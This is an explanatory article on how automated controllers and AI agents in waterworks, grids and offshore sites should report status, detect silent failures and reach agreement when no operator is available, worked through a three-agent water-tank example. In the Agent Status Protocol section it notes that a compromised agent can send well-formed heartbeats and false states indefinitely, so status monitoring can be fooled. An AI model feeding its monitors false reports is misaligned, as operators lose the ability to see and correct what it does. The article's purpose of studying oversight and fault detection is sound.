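# How automated controllers in critical infrastructure should report, escalate and act when no human operator is available

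## Controllers, operators and four ways an operator can be unavailable

Power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks all depend on automatic control. A *controller* is any automated device or program that reads measurements and adjusts equipment. It can be a small box that starts a pump when a tank runs low, or a program that balances the output of several power stations. Most controllers follow fixed rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Some now use machine learning, and a few are *AI agents*, a newer kind of program that uses a learned model to choose and take actions towards a goal. Nearly all controllers have an *operator*, the person responsible for the equipment, who watches the readings and handles whatever the controllers cannot.

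Engineers have had to decide what a controller should do when the operator does not respond since the first unattended pumping stations. A float switch has only one action, which its designer knows. Learned models make the problem harder because an AI agent may have many actions, and its designer cannot list in advance when it will take each one.

### The layers of control

Engineers call the equipment and software that act on the physical world *operational technology*, or OT, to distinguish it from office computing, and usually draw it as a stack of layers. The best-known drawing, the Purdue model, numbers the layers from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, uses the model to sort out where AI belongs.

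Level 0 consists of the field devices, the sensors and actuators that measure or act on the process directly, such as a level gauge, a valve or a pump motor. Level 1 holds the local controllers, typically programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers that repeatedly read the gauge and switch the pump according to rules. Level 2 supervises a single process or production line. Its software, often a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, gathers readings from many local controllers, displays them and lets a person change settings. Level 3 does the same for a whole site or part of a company's region, and keeps the long-term record of readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, which the company uses for planning, purchasing and accounting.

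The control room is a place rather than a level, and the people in it work through the screens of levels 2 and 3, sometimes far from the equipment. Higher levels of the stack react more slowly but cover more of the system. A PLC reacts in a fraction of a second and monitors one pump, while control room staff take minutes to react and monitor the whole town's water supply. A PLC generally keeps running its own program when the link above it fails, so losing the control room need not stop the water.

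Designers try to keep protection systems separate from this stack. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit, and a safety system shuts a valve when the pressure passes a limit. The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, lists interference with equipment protection and interference with safety systems as two distinct hazards, because the first endangers costly machinery and the second endangers lives. Good protection has its own sensors and logic, so a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it as well. The tradeoff for this independence is that it can perform very few functions. A relay can disconnect a line, but it cannot work out which district should get the remaining power.

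### Where AI sits today

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners divide AI in OT roughly by type. Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast a value or flag an odd reading, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which take instructions and answer in ordinary text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. At level 1, according to the agencies, some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help hold equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, a model may search SCADA data for early signs of a failing machine and alert the operator. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Their examples include both established and potential uses, so their table shows where AI can be used but not how widely companies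 have installed it.

Grid companies have brought language models closer to the control room than that division suggests, mostly to read and sort information. The clearest case is the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes a system of several cooperating agents, now in use there, that reviews requests to take generators and lines out of service. Each night it analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the human reviewers start work. One agent monitors critical outages as conditions change and sends alerts. The reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the system with the grid operator, so the performance figures come from an interested party.

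Other tools are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a free test version of a program that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and ranks the urgent ones. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm tool that runs a model on the premises, so grid data doesn't have to leave the site. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes AI agents for grid analysis. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department is paying for more tools to support operators in real time. None of these tools lets a model operate the grid's switches. The consultancy Verdantix, in its *Market Insight*, judges that AI in grid operations "remains limited in real-time autonomous control", citing security, regulation and operational risk.

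Water treatment has gone further. K-water, the South Korean state water company, uses AI to operate plant equipment directly. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, sensors measure water quantity and quality from the source to the customer, and the SCADA system collects the readings. A model trained on three years of plant data computes the best control values, which the AI applies by operating the equipment, including turning pumps on and off. K-water began with a pilot at its Hwaseong plant and had converted 43 large plants by the end of 2025, the Korean newspaper Asia Today (2026) reported. It has since sold the system to a plant in Ho Chi Minh City, according to The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam*. The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026) reports that a draft international standard based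 on the technology has passed its official vote.

K-water's scale of autonomy has three levels, and in May 2026 Asia Today put these plants at the first, with the AI working alongside staff on site. The company's 2022 strategy aimed for fully autonomous plants by 2030, but the Asia Today article gives 2030 as the target for level 2, so the date for full autonomy is unclear. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government summary of the Hwaseong plant, from before the wider roll-out, lists 25 employees working in four-person teams over two shifts. The benefits K-water has published are mainly savings of more than 4% on chemicals and more than 5% on electricity. These figures help a utility judge whether the system pays for itself, but they don't measure how it behaves when a gauge fails and the control room is empty.

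Offshore oil and gas has the opposite combination, with few people on site and little AI so far. The Norwegian company Aker BP is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 kilometres from the coast, and will run them from a control room in Stavanger. Two will normally have nobody on board. In the trade magazine POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, presented the project as a step towards starting a platform with one button. Production begins only in 2027, though, and the AI is to come later. Aker BP is also testing an inspection robot on another unmanned platform, Fenris, before production starts there. It may try robots as a "night operator" elsewhere, according to Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026). An unmanned buoy that provides control for subsea wells, run by the engineering firms Bilfinger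 and Schneider Electric, has operated for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, according to World Oil's *Autonomous offshore buoy completes 1,000 hours in North Sea pilot* (2026).

The hard case is a learned model directly controlling equipment with no person nearby. In 2026 these two conditions mostly occur separately, with learned models in control at K-water's plants and no one nearby at the North Sea installations. Both industries plan to combine them within a few years.

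### Four kinds of unavailability

Conventional practice assumes that a person can step in. NIST recommends that a control system degrade gracefully from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more involved operators, to manual operation with no automation. Each step relies more on the operator, so neither fallback is available if no operator can take over.

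An operator is *unavailable* when the responsible person is absent, cut off, overloaded, or too slow for the process. Any of these can leave a problem unhandled, but their causes and remedies differ.

The simplest case is absence, when the operator is asleep, ill or away from the post. In September 2025 the only human air traffic controller on duty at Ajaccio in Corsica fell asleep as a flight from Paris was preparing to land. The pilots' radio calls to the tower went unanswered, and firefighters and police went to wake him, according to The Independent's *Packed flight forced to circle skies around French airport*. The French civil aviation authority told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that the plane circled over the sea for 18 minutes and then landed safely. The damage was limited because the crew could circle safely while they waited and the airport had other people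 to send.

A cut-off operator is awake and at the desk but has lost the connection to the equipment. NIST's guide divides the problem into *loss of view*, when the operator can no longer see what the process is doing, and *loss of control*, when commands no longer reach it. Either can occur without the other. In December 2015 intruders took over dispatchers' workstations at Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened breakers at substations, and disabled devices that carried commands to those sites. The dispatchers were present throughout, but crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

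An overloaded operator is present and connected but has more work than anyone could handle. Khuhro reports that the California ISO receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages each day, and that reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of analyst time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. One analyst working round the clock would fall 16 hours further behind every day, which is why the work takes a team and why the grid operator wanted software to help. This is routine planning work, so there are days or weeks to absorb a backlog. In an emergency there are only minutes, as Waymo's remote staff found when a San Francisco power cut in December 2025 set off a rush of requests from the company's driverless cars.

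In the last kind of unavailability, the operator is awake, connected and attentive, but the process moves faster than a person can follow. At a water treatment plant, the operator traditionally sets the chemical dose by testing a sample in the laboratory, comparing the result with a reference table and adjusting the dose by hand. Shin (2025), in slides that argue for automatic dosing, puts the response to a sudden change in water quality at more than 30 minutes, during which water keeps flowing through the plant. A short circuit on a power line is a more extreme case, because a relay must clear it long before anyone could read the alarm.

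Each kind of unavailability needs a different response. Someone else can stand in for an absent operator, and a second communication path can reach one cut off by a broken link. An overloaded operator needs fewer and better-sorted messages, and calling a colleague helps only if the colleague is not overloaded too. If the operator is too slow, somebody has to decide beforehand what the controller will do, because a louder alarm or a second phone number won't help.

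### The time budget and the town's tank

Whether an operator is too slow depends on the process as much as on the person. The *time budget* is the time between a fault and the harm it will cause if nobody acts. Noticing the fault, reaching a person, deciding and carrying out the decision must all fit inside it:

*time to notice + time to reach someone + time to decide + time to act < time budget*

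An engineer who needs an hour to reach the site is available for a fault that takes eight hours to cause harm, but effectively unavailable for one that takes ten minutes.

In this invented example, a town has a water tank that holds 2,000 m³ and currently contains 1,200 m³. The town draws 300 m³ an hour and the pumps deliver 400 m³ an hour when they are on, so they normally need to run three-quarters of the time. The town keeps the lowest 600 m³ as a fire reserve for hydrants. Three AI agents look after the system. A pump agent runs the pumps, a tank agent monitors the water level, and a supervising agent oversees the other two. At night, one operator is on call at home.

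The volume after *t* hours is the starting volume plus the difference between inflow and outflow, multiplied by *t*. Setting that equal to a limit and solving for time gives

*time budget = (limit − current volume) ÷ (inflow − outflow)*

With the pumps stopped, inflow is zero and the tank loses 300 m³ an hour. With the pumps stuck on, it gains 100.

| Fault | Limit | Volume to go | Net flow | Time budget |
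|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps stopped | Fire reserve, 600 m³ | 600 m³ | −300 m³/h | 2 hours |
| Pumps stopped | Empty, 0 m³ | 1,200 m³ | −300 m³/h | 4 hours |
| Pumps stuck on | Overflow, 2,000 m³ | 800 m³ | +100 m³/h | 8 hours |

These figures assume that no separate protection device acts and that demand stays constant. If demand fell to 150 m³ an hour overnight, the tank would take four hours to fall to the fire reserve, but pumps stuck on would overfill it in 3 hours and 12 minutes. Overfilling, the fault with the longest budget at average demand, would then be the most urgent. A budget calculated only for average demand can therefore be misleading at night, when the operator is asleep.

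The time available to respond also runs from the fault, not from the alarm. Suppose the pumps stop at 02:00 and the tank agent raises an alarm 20 minutes later, when the volume falls to 1,100 m³. If the operator needs 15 minutes to wake, answer the phone and understand the message, and then 45 minutes to drive to the pumping station, she arrives at 03:20, 40 minutes before the tank reaches the fire reserve. If she misses the first call and the next one comes half an hour later, she arrives with only 10 minutes left.

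After the pumps restart at 04:00, the tank refills at only 100 m³ an hour, so each hour without pumps takes three hours of pumping to recover, and the volume is back at 1,200 m³ at 10:00. If the pumps stopped again at 05:00, the tank would hold 700 m³ and the budget would be 20 minutes.

The three harms differ in severity. An overflow wastes treated water and may flood the ground around the tank. A level below the fire reserve does harm only if there is a fire, but that harm could be severe. An empty tank leaves the town without water. The faults also need opposite remedies, since switching the pumps off stops an overflow but causes a shortage. No single response is therefore right for an agent that does not know which fault it faces, and its only way to find out may be another agent's report, which could be wrong.

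The tank is a small example for working through what the three agents should tell one another, whom they should call, and what they may do if nobody answers.

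## What a status report shows and what silence means

A *status report* is a message in which a controller states what it observes, infers or is doing, with the source and the time. Suppose the tank agent reports at 02:20 that the tank holds 1,100 m³, that the pumps have stopped, and that it will call the operator. These are different kinds of statement, and a receiver has to check each one differently.

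The volume is an *observation*, a value that a sensor produced at a particular moment, and a second gauge can confirm it. The statement that the pumps have stopped is an *inference*. The tank agent has no data from the pumps, but the volume is falling by 300 m³ an hour, which is the town's normal use, and this suggests that nothing is flowing in. A closed inlet valve would produce the same readings, and so would a burst main that raised the outflow to 700 m³ an hour while the pumps ran normally. The inference could therefore be wrong even if the gauge is accurate, so checking it requires data from the pumps themselves, such as the current their motors draw.

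The tank agent's call to the operator is an *intention*, so nobody can verify it until the call is due. In the meantime it can do harm, because the other agents may rely on the tank agent to call and not call themselves. The intention therefore needs a deadline, after which the other agents assume that the call has failed.

Inferences cause the most trouble when the next person treats them as observations. This happened on 14 August 2003, when a blackout hit much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the Midwest, ran a *state estimator*, a program that combines measurements from part of the grid with a model of the whole network to calculate voltages and flows everywhere. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, found that the model still included a line in southern Ohio that had tripped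 at 14:02. The measured flows didn't fit the model, so the program could not reach a solution. At 15:09 an engineer named the line as the likely problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept trying to get a solution from the incorrect model for about 20 minutes, until the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line was out.

The state estimator's failure was visible because the estimator compares its result with the measurements and shows how much they differ. An AI agent that reports "the pumps have stopped" gives no such error figure, so its designer has to make it list the readings behind that conclusion.

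### What the arrival of a report proves

A fresh report shows that the sender was running a moment ago. It doesn't show that the sender is still doing its work, because one part of a program can keep sending messages on a timer after the part that reads the gauge has frozen. Even a program that reads its gauge every second can report a wrong level if the gauge has stuck or an intruder has taken over the program.

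| Question | Check | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender running? | A regular message with a time limit | A frozen program whose timer still works |
| Is its work advancing? | A counter that only completed work increases, or a test signal sent through the whole chain | A program that repeats a useless step, or one that reads a stuck gauge |
| Is the content true? | A second sensor, a physical limit, or a peer with its own view | Two sources with the same fault |

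The checks in the lower rows are harder to implement. A regular message needs only a clock and a network, while checking the content needs equipment or knowledge that the sender doesn't control. Designers are therefore tempted to rely on the easiest check for all three questions.

### Why a timeout cannot tell a dead controller from a slow one

A *heartbeat* is a small message sent at fixed intervals to show that the sender is still running. If one doesn't arrive, the sender may have crashed or be busy, or the network may have dropped or delayed the message. A *failure detector* is a program that has to judge which of these has happened.

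In 1996 Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. No waiting time is then long enough to prove that a program has crashed and is not just "very slow". They therefore accepted that failure detectors make mistakes and described them by two properties. *Completeness* means that the detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed. *Accuracy* limits how often it suspects programs that are still running. Completeness alone is easy to achieve by always suspecting every program, and accuracy alone by never suspecting any.

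One practical failure detector lengthens its timeout after each false alarm. Every program regularly sends the others a message that it is running. If one is silent for longer than the timeout, the others put it on a list of suspected crashes. If a message then arrives, they take it off the list and allow it a longer silence next time. This makes false alarms rarer, but each extension also delays the detection of a real crash. In a waterworks, the timeout would have to stay well below the time available to respond to a failure.

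Chandra and Toueg also designed their algorithms to limit the damage from a bad detector. If it keeps wrongly reporting that healthy programs have failed, the group may never reach a decision, but its members never reach contradictory ones. Controllers can similarly be designed so that a false suspicion leads to a phone call and not to a valve opening. But a database can wait for a decision without much harm, while a controller can't, because the tank keeps emptying.

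The tolerable number of false alarms depends on who receives them. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, compared two detectors that watch a healthy program. One repeatedly judges it correctly for 12 time units and then wrongly suspects it for 4, while the other is right for 3 and wrong for 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many false alarms. The number of alarms matters to an operator who is woken by each one, but their duration matters more for a backup controller that must stand still during each false suspicion. The paper therefore describes a detector by its detection time, the time between its mistakes and the duration of each mistake.

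In the tank example, waiting slightly longer before raising the alarm prevents most false alarms. Suppose the tank agent sends a heartbeat every minute over a radio link that loses one message in a hundred at random. If the supervising agent raises the alarm after two and a half minutes of silence, two lost messages in a row cause a false alarm, which happens about once a week. If it waits one minute longer, a false alarm takes three lost messages in a row, which happens about once in two years. The extra minute is small compared with the two-hour budget. Real links tend to lose messages in bursts, though, so the true rates would be higher.

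A receiver usually restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, so a delayed heartbeat can also make it lose time. Suppose the tank agent sends a heartbeat at 02:00 and then crashes, and the congested radio link delivers that heartbeat ten minutes late. By then the supervising agent has correctly raised an alarm. When the heartbeat arrives at 02:10, the supervising agent withdraws the alarm, restarts the timer and doesn't raise the alarm again until 02:12:30.

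Chen and colleagues avoid this by tying each deadline to the time of sending. If the sender transmits every η minutes and the receiver allows a margin of δ, then heartbeat number *i*, sent at time σ*ᵢ*, is due at

τ*ᵢ* = σ*ᵢ* + δ

From that moment until the next deadline, the receiver counts the sender as alive only if it has received heartbeat *i* or a later one. A sender that crashes just after sending heartbeat *i* never sends the next one, which was due at σ*ᵢ* + η + δ, so the receiver detects the crash within η + δ, however late the last message arrives. With an interval of one minute and a margin of one and a half, the alarm comes by 02:02:30, and the heartbeat that arrives at 02:10 does not affect this. The basic version needs synchronised clocks, which is one reason a report should carry both the time of the event and the time of arrival.

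### The Agent Status Protocol

All of this work predates AI agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to them. The paper is version 0.1 of a proposal, dated 16 October 2026, and no standards body has reviewed it. It reports no trials and lists tests by independent adopters as future work. It is for fleets of office agents, conversations among several agents, and programs that screen agents' output. It doesn't list industrial control among its uses, so it offers ideas for a waterworks but no evidence that they would work there.

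Each agent sends short messages to a *status server*, a program that keeps the current state of all agents and passes it on to dashboards and other software. The agent first registers and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, from every second to every 300 seconds. Any other message from the agent also counts as a heartbeat, but messages about it from others do not.

If nothing arrives for 2.5 declared intervals, the server marks the agent *unreachable*. In the draft's example, this happens to a web-browsing agent with a 10-second interval 25 seconds after its last message arrives. The factor of 2.5 leaves room for one lost heartbeat and some delay. A server may use a different factor, but not one below 2. An agent with the longest permitted interval could be down for twelve and a half minutes before the server marked it unreachable, which is acceptable for the tank but too long for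 a process with a time budget of ten minutes. The timer also runs from the last arrival, so it has the weakness that Chen and colleagues described, although each message carries an event time that a better rule could use.

Only the server can set this state, since an agent that has stopped running can't report it. The dashboard keeps showing the last known task, labeled as stale. If the agent gave an address for health checks, the server may also send a request there. A reply suggests that the agent is running and only its reporting has failed. If there is no reply, the agent may have stopped or the link may be down.

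A separate mechanism, optional in this version, checks whether the work is advancing. The agent includes a counter in each heartbeat and raises it whenever it completes a step, such as a call to its language model or to a tool. It also declares how long the counter may stay unchanged. If the counter stays unchanged for that long while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent *stalled*. The draft recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main loop, so that they also stop if the loop is blocked.

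This leaves two gaps that matter when no operator is available. An agent that keeps making the same useless model call completes a step each time, so its counter keeps rising. The server also doesn't apply the stalled rule to tasks that are waiting on purpose, including those that await a person's approval, so an agent that asks a sleeping operator for permission can look healthy all night. The draft partly addresses both gaps with an optional maximum duration, after which the server may declare the task timed out. For unattended equipment, a designer should probably make that limit compulsory and derive it from the time budget.

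The remaining rules cover cases where other sources contradict an agent's report on itself. If the server marks an agent unreachable, or a supervising program reports that it has crashed, that overrides the agent's last report until the agent sends a new message. When a fellow agent reports trouble, for example that its calls to the agent keep timing out, the server shows this beside the agent's own health report and does not replace it. Observers see both and should notice the disagreement. The draft leaves open whether several such reports together should outweigh the agent's own. The next section covers votes of that kind.

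Under the draft, an agent can't lift a quarantine imposed on it by a screening program or an operator, and a screening program can't lift one imposed by an operator. But the draft counts software acting on a person's behalf as an operator, so the entry "cleared by operator" would not prove that a person had lifted the quarantine.

Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent can send well-formed heartbeats and false states indefinitely. Their protocol omits the content of the agents' work to protect confidential data, and it has no standard field for a measurement such as a tank level. The protocol can help show that an agent is running and, with the counter, that it is busy, but confirming that the tank really holds 1,100 m³ requires another channel.

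### Timestamps, quality flags and lifetimes in substations

For years, devices that follow IEC 61850, a family of international standards for communication in substations, have sent values together with information about how far to rely on them.

Part of this information is the time. *Time in Substation Protection and Control Systems* (2020) describes a time tag in UTC that shows how old the data is, with an accuracy that depends on the application. Clocks can be wrong, so under the IEC standard's rules (IEC, 2020) the timestamp also includes whether the device's clock is synchronised with an outside source and how accurate that clock is.

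A status report also gives each value an overall validity, which can be good, questionable or invalid, and quality flags that give the reason. The flags can show that a value is outside its expected range, that the reference behind it may be out of calibration, that a signal is flickering between on and off, or that a monitoring function has detected a failure. One flag, *oldData*, means that no update came within a set time, so the value may have changed since. Others show that a value is only a test, or that an operator has frozen it, for example before switching off an auxiliary power supply. A separate field records where the value came from, because a device may transmit a substitute for the measurement. Without this information, the reader can't tell these cases apart from the number on the screen.

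Protective relays, which send one another the fastest messages, also have to interpret silence. *Improving Reliability and Security of Protection Algorithms Via Signal Message Supervision* (Franco, Rocha and Dolezilek, 2016) starts with the older method, in which the voltage on a copper wire represents a signal. Zero volts means "off", but a cut wire also gives zero volts, so the receiver can't distinguish an "off" signal from a broken connection.

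Digital messages solve this by repetition. When a signal changes, the relay sends a message at once, repeats it after about 4 milliseconds, and then lengthens the gaps until it reaches a steady pace, typically one message a second, which it keeps even if nothing happens. Every message includes its own lifetime, which is three times the sending interval during the initial burst and twice the interval at the steady pace. If the lifetime runs out before a new message arrives, the receiver treats the data as stale. The Agent Status Protocol uses a factor of 2.5, but its agents declare one interval when they register, whereas a relay can shorten the limit when a signal changes, which is when a lost message would matter most.

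Franco and colleagues calculate how much a careless setting delays detection of a failed link. If the link fails straight after the first message about a fault, a receiver that uses the messages' true lifetimes detects the failure within 12 milliseconds. One that uses a fixed value of 500 milliseconds takes 1.5 seconds, and one that uses 2 seconds takes 6 seconds. Franco and both colleagues work for a relay manufacturer, and these are worked examples, not field measurements, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

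They also show how a relay can use heartbeats to interpret a missing signal. In their example, a relay guards a transformer that supplies several lines, each with its own relay and breaker. If a line relay detects a fault on its line, it signals the transformer relay to hold back while it opens its own breaker. When the transformer relay detects a fault but receives no such signal from a line, its response depends on that line's heartbeat. If the heartbeat is still arriving, the link is working, so the fault isn't on that line and the transformer relay disconnects immediately. If the heartbeat has stopped, the missing signal doesn't show whether the fault is on that line, so the transformer relay waits 100 milliseconds to give the line's breaker a chance to open.

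### How operators read silence in August 2003

Like the copper wire, an alarm system alerts people when something changes and is otherwise quiet, so its users learn to read quiet as normal. FirstEnergy, a utility with lines in northern Ohio, lost its alarms on the afternoon of the blackout, and its operators didn't notice. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the failure almost minute by minute.

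FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then got stuck on a single event, and new data piled up behind it until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to MISO and to AEP, a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same data by searching many separate screens, but they had no reason to search because nothing notified them that the alarms had failed.

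At 14:27 a high-voltage line touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected itself. AEP saw this at its end of the line and phoned FirstEnergy five minutes later. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for the event, and its operator dismissed the call as either inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. More calls followed during the next hour from MISO, another grid coordinator, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff, and the operators judged them all against an alarm list that had stopped updating.

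When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, its software moved automatically to a backup computer, including the alarm program, which was still stuck. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several components fail for one shared reason. The backup protected FirstEnergy against a broken machine, but the fault was in the software that both machines ran.

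Each failure automatically paged the company's computer staff, who began repairs without telling the control room. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server. Their diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, so they concluded that they had fixed it. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were coming in. Meanwhile, the chart recorders on the control room wall kept feeding paper while the pens drew the last valid value as a flat line. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

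The restart check proved that the programs were running, and the staff took this as proof that the programs were doing their work again. The moving charts made old values look current. From 15:05 to 15:41, three more failures took major lines out of service. Each line had touched an overgrown tree, and the lines were loaded to 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. The operators reported the missing alarms to the computer staff at 15:42, and the cascade began at about 16:06.

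The stuck program did not cause the whole blackout on its own. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns against explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and attributes the blackout to decisions that people and organisations made, or failed to make, beforehand. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow and did not routinely study what the loss of a further line would do. MISO also received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff missed them. Working alarms would have given the operators an hour between the first lost line and the cascade, though nobody can know how well they would have used it.

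Two NERC reliability standards guard against alarm processors failing silently. *TOP-010-1(i)* requires transmission operators to keep a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators like MISO. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat monitors as an example and adds that a stalled alarm processor must not bring down its monitor.

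A heartbeat that showed only that the process was running would have passed at FirstEnergy, where the process kept running after the restart. A better monitor would feed a labelled test alarm into the system every few minutes and ring a bell if it failed to appear on the operator's screen. That checks the entire path, including the part that got stuck. The monitor also needs a way to mark the alarm as a test, as the IEC's test flag does for substation values.

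### A report from the tank agent, field by field

At 02:20 the pumps have been off for 20 minutes. The tank agent sends a report every minute. The pump agent is running, but it reports that the pumps are on.

| Field | Content | Why the receiver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and number | Tank agent, report 5,207 | Shows whether a report is missing or out of order |
| Time of measurement | 02:20:00, clock synchronised, accurate to 1 second | Gives the age of the reading, however late it arrives |
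| Progress | 140 gauge readings processed since midnight | Rises only if the agent is still reading the gauge |
| Observation | 1,100 m³, level gauge, quality good, measured and not substituted | Can be compared with a second gauge |
| Calculation | Falling by 300 m³ an hour since 02:00 | Others can repeat it from earlier reports |
| Inference | No water is entering; the pumps have probably stopped. A closed inlet valve or a burst main would look the same | Shows what to check next |
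| Conflicting report | Pump agent, 02:19: pumps on. Source: its own start command. No motor current reading | Keeps the disagreement visible |
| Time budget | Fire reserve reached at 04:00 if outflow stays at 300 m³ an hour | Shows how long there is to act, and on what assumption |
| Intention | Phone the on-call operator at 02:21 and report the result by 02:23 | Lets another agent call if no result appears |
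| Lifetime | Next report due 02:21; stale after 02:22:30 | Gives silence a meaning |

The most useful line in the status report is the one showing that two agents disagree, one reporting "pumps on" and the other "pumps stopped". The pump agent has recorded only that it sent a start command, and it infers that the pumps are running. If both agents had sent one-line summaries, the supervising agent would have had no basis for choosing between them. With the sources attached, the supervising agent can see that neither agent has checked the pumps directly and that a motor current reading would remove most of the doubt.

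The agent should also report unknown values explicitly. If the gauge failed, it should leave the volume field blank, set the quality to invalid and give the last good reading with its time. A zero could be mistaken for an empty tank, and repeating 1,100 as the current volume would look as reassuring as FirstEnergy's flat lines.

Now suppose that the agent sends a normal report at 02:00, with 1,200 m³ in the tank, and then nothing. After two and a half minutes the supervising agent should suspect that something is wrong with the tank agent or its link. It has learned nothing new about the water, but the old reading still limits what the volume can be. The fastest fall in the example is 300 m³ an hour, with the pumps off at average demand. The fastest rise is 250, with the pumps stuck on and only 150 m³ an hour going out at night. After *t* hours of silence, the volume therefore lies between

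1,200 − 300*t* and 1,200 + 250*t*

After half an hour the range is 1,050 to 1,325 m³, which is no danger. After two hours it is 600 to 1,700 m³, so the tank could already be at its fire reserve. The range holds only if its assumptions do, and a burst main would drain the tank much faster than the lower limit allows for. The supervising agent therefore has two deadlines. By 02:02:30 it should start looking for another way to get a reading. If it hasn't found one by 03:00, it has to treat the tank as if the pumps had stopped, because the operator needs an hour to get to the pumping station.

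## Reaching agreement when some controllers are faulty or cut off

At 02:20 the pump agent reports that the pumps are on, and the tank agent reports that they have probably stopped. The agents have to settle whether the pumps are running before any of them moves equipment. A group has reached *agreement* on a fact when every working member has recorded the same value for it. That value can still be wrong, because if all three agents rely on the same stuck gauge, they can agree that the tank holds 1,100 m³ while it runs dry.

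Agreement matters because controllers that act on different values can work against each other. For example, one might start a pump while another closes the pump's outlet valve. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked out how many members a group needs in order to agree despite faults, and what the group has to assume about its network.

### Why acknowledgements never make both sides certain

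Suppose the tank agent also controls the inlet valve, and running the pumps against a closed valve would damage them. Each agent should act at 02:30 only if the other does too. The tank agent sends "open at 02:30" over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. It can't rely on the pump agent to act until it receives an acknowledgement. The pump agent sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, so it needs an acknowledgement of its acknowledgement, and so on.

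This is the *two generals problem*, named after two armies that can win only by attacking together and whose messengers the enemy may capture. No number of acknowledgements solves it. Suppose some exchange of messages did make both sides certain enough to attack, and take the shortest such exchange. Its last message may get lost. The sender hears nothing afterwards, so it attacks whether or not the message arrived. The receiver must then also attack without it, or the sender would attack alone. The exchange therefore works without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest.

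Engineers accept this uncertainty but reduce it and limit the harm it can cause. Sending each message several times makes it unlikely that every copy gets lost. The agents can also act in sequence, with the pump agent starting the pumps only after the tank agent confirms that it has opened the valve. If the confirmation gets lost, the valve is open and the pumps stay idle, which delays the refill but damages nothing.

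### Why three controllers are too few and four are enough

In the two generals problem, every message that arrives is true. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies a worse case, in which a faulty member may send conflicting messages to other members. Engineers call this a *Byzantine fault*, after the paper's story of a Byzantine army in which some generals are traitors. The fault can occur without bad intent, because a failing transmitter can garble a message for one receiver and not for another.

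A sender has to pass one value to several receivers under two conditions:

1. All working receivers use the same value.
2. If the sender is working, they use the value it sent.

Suppose the tank agent sends "low" or "high" to the pump agent and to the supervising agent, which then report to each other what they received. At most one of the three agents is faulty.

Suppose first that the supervising agent is the faulty one. The tank agent sends "low" to both other agents, but the supervising agent tells the pump agent that it received "high". The pump agent has to use "low", because the sender is working.

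Now suppose the tank agent is faulty and sends "low" to the pump agent and "high" to the supervising agent. The supervising agent correctly passes on "high". The pump agent has received the same messages as before, so it again uses "low". By the same reasoning, the supervising agent has to use "high", which it heard directly. Two working agents now hold different values, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and his co-authors warn that informal arguments of this kind often mislead in this field, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof.

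A fourth agent removes the problem. Let a logging agent join the receivers, and let each receiver take the majority of three values, the one it heard directly and the two that the others pass on. If the tank agent is faulty and sends "low" to one receiver and "high" to the other two, this happens:

| Receiver | Heard directly | Heard from the other two | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump agent | low | high, high | high |
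| Supervising agent | high | low, high | high |
| Logging agent | high | low, high | high |

All three end up with the same value. If a receiver is faulty instead, each working receiver still has two correct values against one false one. A faulty sender may also send nothing, so the receivers need a substitute value that the designer has fixed in advance. The table also shows that a group can follow the procedure correctly and still agree on a wrong value, as it does here if the tank is low.

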